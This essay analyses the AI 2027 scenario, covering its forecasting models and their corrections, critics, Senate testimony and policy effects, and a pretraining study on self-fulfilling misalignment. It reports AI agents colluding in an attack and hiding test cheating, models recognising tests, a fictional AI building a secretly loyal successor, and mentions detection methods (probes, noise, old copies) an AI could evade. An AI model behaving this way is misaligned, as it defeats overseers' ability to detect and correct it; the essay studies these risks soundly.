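*AI 2027* sets its main events within a single year, so OpenBrain's committee has to decide quickly. In March 2027 the company gets a *superhuman coder*, an AI that can do any coding task its best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply. Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human, arrives in September. The committee votes in October, and superintelligence follows by the end of the year.

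Real investigations take longer than this schedule allows. OpenAI published its full technical report on the Hugging Face breach 37 days after linking the breach to its own model. An investigation of that length would use up more than half of OpenBrain's two-month lead. In that time, OpenBrain would do about five years of research at 50 times normal speed.

Forecasters distinguish *timelines*, or when AI reaches a milestone such as automating all coding, from *takeoff*, or how long it then takes to reach superintelligence. Most public arguments about *AI 2027* are about timelines, but takeoff matters more for the October meeting because it affects how long the committee has to judge the evidence. If every event happened five years later but at the same pace, the committee would have no more time.

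### A story set in the most likely year

The *modal year* for an event is the single most likely one. The *median year* is the year by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. For a new technology the median is often later, because the event can't happen in the past but could happen decades from now or never. Suppose a forecaster in 2025 gives AGI these chances of arriving:

| Year | Chance | Running total |
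|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10% | 10% |
| 2027 | 20% | 30% |
| 2028 | 15% | 45% |
| 2029 | 10% | 55% |
| 2030 | 8% | 63% |
| 2031–2040 | 22% | 85% |
| Later or never | 15% | 100% |

The forecaster's most likely year for AGI to arrive is 2027, and the median year is 2029. The forecaster could sensibly set a story in 2027 while giving an 80% chance that AGI won't arrive that year.

According to AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview with one of the scenario's co-authors, the schedule in *AI 2027* roughly matched Kokotajlo's median forecast when the team started writing. His median had moved later by the time they published, but the team still considered 2027 one of the most likely years. The AI Futures Project disclosed the later medians in the scenario's first footnote, which many readers probably never saw.

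Newspapers then reported a delay. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), the AI Futures Project complained that the *Guardian*, the *Independent* and others had compared its old modal year with the median from a new model. The same comparison in the table above would suggest a two-year delay, although the forecaster hadn't changed any numbers. The articles also treated a date based on Lifland's assumptions as Kokotajlo's view. The group admitted that it had not reported its old medians or its new modal year very prominently.

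### Extending a trend in task length

The original case for 2027 relied heavily on METR's *time horizon*, the length of the tasks that an AI can complete with a given reliability, such as 80%. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled person. METR found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2024, and about every four months since.

One version of the April 2025 model started from a time horizon of 15 minutes that doubled in 4.5 months. The forecasters had to guess what time horizon a superhuman coder would need. Lifland chose ten years, and his colleague Nikola Jurkovic chose six weeks.

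Ten years of work is about 20,000 hours, or roughly 16 doublings from 15 minutes. If every doubling takes 4.5 months, the AI's time horizon reaches ten years in 72 months. The forecasters gave a 40–45% probability to a curve in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. On that curve, 16 doublings take only about 37 months, and the time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, because 4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … adds up to 4.5/0.1. The model also assumed that AI would speed up AI research, which made the dates even earlier.

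A computational physicist who writes as titotal criticized this model in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* (2025). The 45-month limit doesn't depend on AI's starting ability, so the curve would reach infinity on the same date even if today's AI could do only a nanosecond of work. When titotal ran the model backwards, it implied that help from AI had made AI research about 66% faster than in 2022, while Jurkovic's own estimate was 3–30%. A graph that the team had shared widely did not come from the model.

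titotal also drew six curves that arguably fitted METR's data. They put the superhuman coder anywhere from less than a year away to ten years away, and on one curve it never arrived.

AI Futures Project conceded several of these points in its *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* and paid titotal $500. The backwards result came from a bug, and fixing it made the median date for a superhuman coder nine months later. Corrections prompted by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, together with a few of the group's own, moved the median with Lifland's assumptions from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

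The group still defended the accelerating curve, arguing that an AI that beats people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, so if such an AI ever exists, the trend must speed up at some point. It answered the nanosecond objection by saying that anyone who lowers the starting time horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, since doublings get easier as AI gets more capable. Both replies are reasonable, but neither shows that the speed-up comes in the next few years rather than much later.

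The AI Futures Project also argued that a rough model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. People have to make decisions that depend on when AGI will arrive, such as whether to go to law school. But a model whose forecast moves by more than two years after two critics check it gives little support for any particular year. The group agreed with titotal that many different curves fit the data.

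### Later dates, then earlier ones

The AI Futures Project released a new model in December 2025, described in *AI Futures Model*. The model first extends the time-horizon trend until AI can do all of a company's coding, allowing for slower growth in chips and staff. It then estimates how long AI takes to match the best researchers' *research taste*, their skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. Finally, it calculates how fast AIs improve themselves once they no longer need human researchers.

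The new model put full coding automation about three to five years later than the old one. In the comparison that gave a five-year difference, about two of those years came from expecting less help from AI before full automation. Slower growth in chips and staff, the need for computing power to run experiments, and revised guesses about the trend each added about a year. The group said these improvements to the model had changed its views more than new evidence about AI had.

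Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median dates for AGI, which they define here as AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all intellectual tasks, have moved in both directions:

| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024, when work on the first draft began | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, when *AI 2027* came out | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
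| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

The April 2026 row comes from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which moved both medians earlier by about a year and a half. Kokotajlo also moved his median for an *automated coder* from late 2029 to mid-2028. A company has an automated coder once it would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. New models had continued the faster trend in time horizons. One of them, Claude Opus 4.6, also impressed Kokotajlo so much that he cut his estimate of the time horizon required for an automated coder from three years to one.

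Some of the uncertainty comes from a single assumption about how much easier or harder each doubling gets. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that varying this assumption could move the December model's date for an automated coder from 2028 to 2049. This is the same part of the model that titotal had criticized. METR's researcher built a simpler model without time horizons or accelerating doublings, and it still predicted that AI would automate 99% of AI research in 2032. Its inputs are also educated guesses, but the accelerating curve seems to matter much more for a date of 2027 than for one in the early 2030s.

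### Grading the story against events

A dated scenario also lets its writers compare it with what happened. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that progress on measurable predictions was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. In AI 2027, AI scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, by mid-2025, but the best real score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario.

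The story reaches superintelligence at the end of 2027, about 33 months after its publication. At 65% of that pace, the same progress would take about 51 months and finish in mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo got the same date, but expected slower growth in chips and staff to delay it to mid-2030. In July they raised their estimate of the pace to about 75%, which would put superintelligence around the end of 2028 on the simple calculation.

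These percentages depend on how the graders, who were grading their own work, combine the predictions. In February, they got 75% when they averaged individual predictions instead of categories, and the median prediction was at 84%.

The part about China has held up less well. In the story, the Chinese government begins merging the country's AI projects in mid-2026. The AI Futures Project wrote in August that this apparently hadn't happened, and that people would probably have heard if it had. The government was therefore apparently racing less hard than the story predicted. The story was roughly right about how close China would be, since Chinese models were about seven months behind the best American ones, compared with six months in the story.

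In the same August update, the group said its forecasts had become slightly earlier and that it felt somewhat more confident in them. It had added two other ways to estimate when an automated coder would arrive, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on *uplift*, which is how many times faster programmers work with AI. All three methods gave similar dates.

The simplest version of the uplift method assumes that programmers' extra speed, which is the uplift minus one, keeps doubling at the same rate. Kokotajlo guessed that programmers at AI companies were working twice as fast, that the extra speed was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would mean an uplift of 20. The extra speed therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. That puts the automated coder at about May 2028.

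Estimates of the current uplift vary widely. Anthropic employees reported an average of about four in a survey, which would bring the date forward to around September 2027. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, the bottom of the range in a METR study, as roughly a lower limit, which would push the date back to spring 2030. METR thought its own figures were too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. The similar results from the three methods are also weaker support than they seem, since the same people chose the inputs and admit that they may have unconsciously picked numbers that fitted their existing views.

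The August forecasts also assume that AI develops as fast as is technically possible, with no government slowing it down. So they don't predict how people will respond to a warning, and a treaty that delayed superintelligence wouldn't prove them wrong.

### Kokotajlo and Erdil in November 2026

By November, Kokotajlo thought AI was slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027. He said so in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion with Google DeepMind researcher Ege Erdil hosted by Patel (2026). Kokotajlo gave a more than 50% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Erdil gave about 20%. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040.

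Erdil mainly doubts that there will be a "software-only singularity". In this version of the intelligence explosion, AIs get so much better at using fixed amounts of chips and roughly fixed amounts of data that research might make ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thinks there isn't enough evidence to expect such a long run of improvements, and puts the chance of one in the next three years at 10–20%. Kokotajlo replied that current weaknesses, such as how much data AI needs to learn, would disappear fairly quickly once AI was doing the research.

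The AI Futures Project's December model partly supports Erdil. With Lifland's middle assumptions, each doubling of research speed takes about 20% longer than the last, so better research taste alone doesn't produce an accelerating explosion. The doublings got faster in 38% of simulations. The model also includes a growing supply of chips, which can keep progress fast even when better taste alone can't.

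The two men disagreed less about what to do than Patel had expected. Both thought the world needed a serious plan even if Erdil's lower estimate was right. They also agreed that America should stop antagonising China if superintelligence will require a global treaty, but Erdil thought it was too early to pause.

Another forecast moved towards Kokotajlo's in 2026. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* raised the estimated chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from around 15% to just under 30%.

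In *AI 2040*, governments agree to a slowdown in 2029, a year before superintelligence would otherwise arrive. If Kokotajlo's November estimate is right, AI will probably have taken over AI research before then, and governments would need to agree sooner than they do in the story.

### If progress takes ten years longer

If the events of *AI 2027* began in 2037 but unfolded just as quickly, the committee would still have a two-month lead and a few weeks to judge the evidence, so the arguments about its decision would hardly change. But people would have ten more years to build equipment for verifying a treaty, write laws that cover internal deployment, and test safety methods on weaker systems.

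Like Forethought, Kokotajlo suspects that the computing power built up before the intelligence explosion would make it faster. In the December model, simulations with early dates tend to have faster takeoffs, which suggests the opposite. China would also have ten years to make the advanced chips it lacks, so America might no longer have a lead to protect.

*AI 2027* goes from the first superhuman coder to superintelligence in about nine months. Progress could instead slow down after the first superhuman coder and take another ten years, and the group behind the scenario considers a less extreme slowdown quite plausible. In December 2025, Lifland gave only a 30% chance that getting from an automated coder to superintelligence would take less than a year, and a 60% chance that it would take less than three years. In August the group changed its model in a way that made very fast takeoffs less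 likely.

The executives' argument for keeping Agent-4 running would be much weaker in a slow takeoff, because OpenBrain would lose much less progress during a pause. If research were moving at 1.5 times the old pace instead of 50 times, a three-month investigation would mean losing four and a half months of progress at the old pace instead of 12.5 years. Outside experts could spend a year examining the evidence, and voters could change the government before the company built anything much more powerful.

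Other reasons for ignoring warnings don't depend on speed. Cotra's Alex learns to behave well whenever people might check, and could do so for ten years as easily as for one. Carlsmith's company would still gain from deploying a risky system while others bore most of the harm. Armstrong and colleagues' model contains no dates, but it assumes that the first powerful AI determines the outcome, which is harder to believe if rivals have years to catch up.

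Slower progress also makes the gradual scenarios more likely. Alder, the insurance firm, would lose customers to Birch every quarter whether superintelligence was two years away or twelve. With ten more years, many more firms could drop their human reviewers before anyone had a system as dangerous as Agent-4.

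## What scenarios do to policy and public debate

A scenario can prepare people for a real decision even if its dates are wrong, and even a fairly accurate one can mislead them. Forecasters usually write scenarios for several purposes, and the evidence that they have achieved some of these is much stronger than the evidence for others.

### What the authors hoped for

*AI 2027* aimed to prompt debate as well as to predict accurately. Scott Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that he hoped the story would make its timeline of three to five years "feel plausible", or at least get people to say specifically why they disagreed. The AI Futures Project offered $100 to anyone who found an error, at least $250 to anyone who changed its mind on an important forecast, and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario.

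Tabletop exercises let officials practice decisions they may have to make. *AI 2040* offers a plan for a president who panics about AI and has no time to write one.

Committing to one path and one year makes a story gripping but can conflict with accuracy, because an honest forecast spreads its probability over many paths and years. Alexander suggested treating *AI 2027* as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there is about a one-in-five chance that AI moves at least that fast. Qualifications like this are easily lost. On the New York Times podcast *Interesting Times*, Ross Douthat told listeners that the forecast suggested "some kind of machine god may be with us" by 2027.

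The group also worked to get attention. Alexander joined Kokotajlo on a podcast, hoping his own fame would make people listen to Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo seemed less concerned about appeal when Semafor asked whether *AI 2040* needed a more optimistic sales pitch. He expected to annoy a lot of people "due to clumsy framing".

Some readers consider *AI 2027* advocacy despite its disclaimers. Its website puts the good ending behind a green button and the bad one behind a red button, which looks like advice to put the government in charge of a single project. An author who wants to alarm people also has a reason to make fictional executives more reckless than real ones. Yudkowsky and Soares tried to avoid this suspicion by making Galvanic, the AI company in their scenario, careful.

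### Disagreement about particular steps

The group has clearly succeeded in getting people to disagree in detail. Besides titotal's criticism of the timelines, Kokotajlo and colleagues describe the writer Steve Newman's objection to their takeoff forecast, which assumed that reaching superintelligence would take about a hundred years of research without help from AI and about a year with it. Newman calculated that research would have to speed up about 250-fold, and pointed out that almost every part of it would have to speed up that much. If 1% of the work stayed at its old pace, research as a whole could never be more than 100 times faster.

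The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied that an AI better than the best human researchers could do all of their work, so no task would have to wait for a person. Newman therefore needed to show that a shortage of computing power for experiments would hold AI back. Their disagreement narrowed from whether such a speed-up was believable to how much an AI could learn from a fixed supply of chips. Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about a similar question.

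Anton Leicht, another critic, thought AI companies would have to sell their best systems widely to keep investors paying for chips. The group answered that private demonstrations would be enough for a year, and pointed to Safe Superintelligence, which was valued at $30 billion without having a product. If Leicht is right, OpenBrain couldn't keep Agent-2 to itself for long, and outsiders would see more of the warning signs.

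Jan Kulveit, who wrote about gradual disempowerment, bet that *AI 2027* would be less accurate than Kokotajlo's 2021 story. Kulveit pays the *AI 2027* team $800 if their scenario proves as accurate by April 2028 and receives $100 if it doesn't, so the team gains on average only if its chance of winning is above one in nine. The blog post announcing the bet included the complaint that the team was "basically giving money away".

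### Readers in high places

Within weeks of its release, almost a million people had visited the *AI 2027* website and 166,000 had watched one interview about it. *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, which introduces an earlier interview by 80,000 Hours, gives a figure of over a million people. The team gave talks at Harvard and OpenAI, and Kokotajlo appeared on programmes as different as the *New York Times* podcast *Hard Fork* and Glenn Beck's conservative talk show.

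The story drew less attention in China. People there could open the website without special software, but many Chinese posts about it got few views or comments. Several gave the same wrong page count, which suggests their writers copied one another.

The best-known reader was Vice President JD Vance, who reportedly read *AI 2027* in spring 2025. In *AI #117*, thezvi cited him as an example of the surprising people who might read such an essay. Vance said the government might consider a pause if AI escaped human control, but he worried that pausing would help China in an arms race. Some people concluded that the scenario had failed, because Vance still saw a pause mainly as a danger to America. Others were impressed that a vice president had discussed a pause at all.

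Neither reaction shows that the scenario changed Vance's mind. American officials had treated China as a great-power rival for more than a decade, so he would probably have worried about China anyway. A scenario influences a decision only if the official would have decided differently without it, and Vance was answering a question rather than making a decision.

### The Senate hearing

In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, given to a Senate subcommittee on September 30, Kokotajlo (2026) warned that companies would soon put AIs in charge of making new AIs and would depend on AI-written explanations to understand what was happening. He also said that tests would soon give almost no evidence of how an AI would behave in new situations, because AIs increasingly know when they are being tested. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has both problems with Agent-4, but Kokotajlo didn't mention the scenario in his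 opening statement and took his examples from the Hugging Face incident.

*Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports Senate testimony about the OpenAI hack. Chris Painter, METR's president, testified that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a cybersecurity test. Roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, and about 700 took part in the attack. They then spent days trying to hide that they had cheated on the test. Marius Hobbhahn, whose virus scenario Schubert criticised, told the senators, "These are our warning shots."

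Kokotajlo asked for much more openness from AI companies, and complained that METR had been able to investigate only one of several incidents, with six days on OpenAI's premises. He also wanted companies to use less of their computing power for AI research. He cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each use about half of theirs this way, and suggested 10% as an example of a lower share.

The subcommittee's chairman, Josh Hawley, was more interested in making companies pay for the damage their AIs cause. Krishnan (2026) reports in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* that several lawmakers supported more public reporting of incidents, but the hearing ended without agreement on what to do next. The support for reporting overlaps with Kokotajlo's first request, but Painter had asked for the same thing and could point to a real break-in, so it is hard to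 give a scenario much of the credit.

Writing scenarios may still have helped Kokotajlo get invited to brief senators. Ajeya Cotra, who invented Magma and Alex, was also due to brief them that month, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*. But both had other reasons to be there, since Cotra had worked on the Hugging Face investigation and Kokotajlo had resigned from OpenAI in protest. In October Kokotajlo spoke remotely to the New York City Council, which was considering whistleblower protections and a city-run "kill switch" for AI. Dugan's *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails* describes the resignation of Jacob Coxon, another witness, as the event that had set off public fears.

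Kokotajlo offered the Senate a way to tell whether companies were acting or only talking. If they really slowed down, their progress towards automating AI research would slow too. In September he gave a 50% chance that they would automate it by the end of 2028, but by November he had moved that date to about a year earlier, so by his own measure the attention had not yet slowed the race.

### Two decisions that followed a scenario

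Influence is easier to trace in smaller decisions. A grants programme run through Astral Codex Ten gave $30,000 to Bengusu Ozcan, whose team at CFG writes scenarios and explains them to European officials. The funders said they were encouraged by the American reception of *AI 2027*, according to the announcement reproduced on the wiki page *AI Futures Project*. The reception of one scenario therefore helped bring in funding for more, though this doesn't show that European officials acted on them.

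Investors may have reacted more dramatically in February 2026, when Citrini Research published a story about the economy in 2028, in which AI agents keep raising output while ordinary people lose the income to buy it. Millions of people viewed the story, and it reportedly caused the share prices of large technology and financial companies to fall. A frightened investor can sell within minutes and lose little if the story turns out to be wrong, whereas a senator has to persuade a majority and a company that pauses may lose its lead.

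### How detail misleads readers and writers

A detailed story can seem more likely than a vague one, even though every added detail makes it less likely. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called this mistake the *conjunction fallacy*. They showed that people often rate two events happening together as more probable than one of them alone, which can't be true.

The claim that a company will keep using an AI it suspects of lying sounds more believable with a motive added, such as that China has stolen an earlier model and is two months behind. But if the original claim has a 30% chance of coming true, and the Chinese theft would be the reason in a third of those cases, the version with the motive has only a 10% chance.

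Philip Tetlock, who studies expert forecasting and is one of the possible judges of Kulveit's bet, found that experts who worked through scenario exercises tended to give too much probability to too many different futures. For example, someone might read CFG's five scenarios and judge each one 30% likely, for a total of 150%, although at most one of the five can happen.

Writers can make the opposite mistake by leaving out unlikely events. One reader of *AI 2027* wrote an alternative in which a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protests delay the intelligence explosion into the next decade. Kokotajlo and colleagues replied that each shock might have a 30% chance, so none belonged in a story made of likely events. Yet if the three are independent, there is a 66% chance that at least one occurs. Choosing the most likely event at every step produces a story with unusually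 few disruptions, which partly explains why the group's median dates were later than those in its story.

The same arithmetic applies to ignored warnings. OpenBrain carries on after warnings in January, April, July and October 2027. If a real company had an 80% chance of carrying on each time, and the decisions were independent, the chance that it carried on all four times would be 41%. It would probably stop at least once, even though carrying on was the more likely choice each time.

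Real decisions wouldn't be independent, because the same executives would face the same rival and would have defended their earlier choices. If a company that ignored the first warning had a 95% chance of ignoring each of the others, the chance of it ignoring all of them would rise to 69%. *AI 2027* is therefore more believable as a story about one company's habits than as a series of separate bad decisions.

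An experiment could show whether readers make these mistakes, which a count of website visitors can't. Researchers would give some people the story and others the same forecasts as a bare list, then ask both groups how likely a company is to ignore a warning. If the story group gave much higher answers, the difference would come from the storytelling.

### Whether talk of a race helps cause one

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argue that describing AI as a race is dangerous even if nobody is racing yet. A government that believes it is in a race has a reason to cut corners on safety and treat other countries as enemies. Other governments see this and respond in the same way, which makes cooperation harder.

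Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's stag hunt shows how this could work. In it, a country should hold back only if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will too. Suppose an official puts that chance at 40%, reads a convincing story about Chinese spies and secret data centres, and lowers the estimate to 30%. The official now has a reason to race. If China notices, it also has a reason to race, and the story has helped cause the behaviour it described.

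The usual reply is that the race exists anyway, so refusing to describe it only leaves people unprepared. If the official's estimate was already 20%, the story does no extra harm and may be a useful warning about where the race leads.

This reply is convincing about the companies but less so about China. Employees at the leading developers have described intense pressure not to slow down, and Kokotajlo told the Senate that Anthropic and OpenAI were racing each other. But by August 2026 China had apparently not merged its AI projects as it does in *AI 2027*, and an official who takes that part of the story as fact may prepare for a race that China hasn't joined.

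Senators brought up China, which Kokotajlo didn't mention in his opening statement to the Senate. Joni Ernst said, "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause." Gary Peters worried that America would fall behind if it accepted limits that China didn't. Ruben Gallego was sceptical, and asked why China's government, which tightly restricts the internet and social media, would let rogue AI agents run loose in its economy.

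The exchange suggests that American politicians already think about a race with China without a scenario to prompt them. It also shows how hard it is to warn them about a race without someone concluding that America has to win it. *AI 2027* gives readers some reason to doubt that conclusion, because in the scenario the Chinese government repeatedly asks for a slowdown and Washington refuses. But readers who remember only that China stole Agent-2 will conclude that America has to win.

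### Stories that AI models read

Developers train language models on text from the internet, which includes stories about AIs that lie and seize power. Some people therefore worry about *self-fulfilling misalignment*, in which a model learns from these stories that AIs are supposed to behave badly.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this by training four models from scratch on different texts. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and was trained on about 550 billion *tokens*, or pieces of words. One was trained on ordinary text, and another on ordinary text with most of the material about AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% artificial documents, including news articles, research papers and science fiction. The AIs in these documents behaved badly in one model's set and well in the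 other's.

The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions about what an AI should do in a difficult situation, each with one good and one bad answer. Another AI, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote the questions based on books, articles and interviews about AI safety. One question draws on the passage in *AI 2027* where Agent-4 works out how to make Agent-5 loyal to Agent-4. The model has to choose between building a successor that follows its developers' goals and building one that secretly keeps the model's own.

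The table shows how often each model chose the bad answer before any training in how to behave as an assistant.

| What the model read | Questions from articles | Questions from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text with most AI material removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

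The textbook questions are a better test of whether the training carries over to new situations, because the artificial documents described situations like those in the article questions. The documents about bad AIs made no difference on the textbook questions, while the documents about good AIs cut the bad answers from 40% to 6%. Random guessing would give the bad answer half the time, so even the worst result in the table is closer to guessing than to consistently choosing the bad answer.

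Tice and colleagues next gave all four models the same further training to make them helpful and safe. When they also instructed the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the bad answer to 34% of the article questions, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about good AIs. The model trained on extra documents about bad AIs now did better than the ordinary one, possibly because bad behaviour is easier to train away when a model has learned to recognise it clearly. Adding the documents about bad AIs in other ways did cause a lasting increase in bad answers.

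These results are good evidence that text about AI can affect how a model answers questions about AI. They are much weaker evidence of harm from any single scenario. *AI 2027* is 71 pages, or very roughly 50,000 tokens. Tice and colleagues added about five billion tokens of documents to the main stage of training, as much text as 100,000 copies of *AI 2027*. The models were also only choosing answers on a test, and a company would find out whether a model acts on such answers only when it gave the model real work.

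AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, had answered this criticism before the experiment. Its *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argued that later training matters much more than the text a model reads first. Claude, for example, behaves mostly like the helpful assistant Anthropic trained it to be and little like the Terminator. The group also cited an experiment by Hu at Anthropic, in which Claude cheated more on a task after reading fake documents that described it as a cheat. Fairly simple training afterwards removed most of the effect.

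Tice and colleagues' results support only part of this argument. In their main comparison, later training removed the harm from the extra documents about bad AIs, but the benefit of reading about good AIs lasted. The group had expected something like that benefit, writing that if bad stories could make an AI worse, developers could give it a million stories about good AIs. The wiki page about the European grant also mentions a grant for computing power to generate stories that the funders hoped to get into AI training data.

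Developers can also leave scenarios out of the training data. This would help with a separate problem, which Max Harms raised when he suggested that Agent-4 would have read *AI 2027* and known what the committee might do. *AI 2027* explains how researchers use noise, probes and old copies of a model to catch it lying, and an AI that wanted to avoid being caught could use that information even if it hadn't learned to imitate Agent-4.
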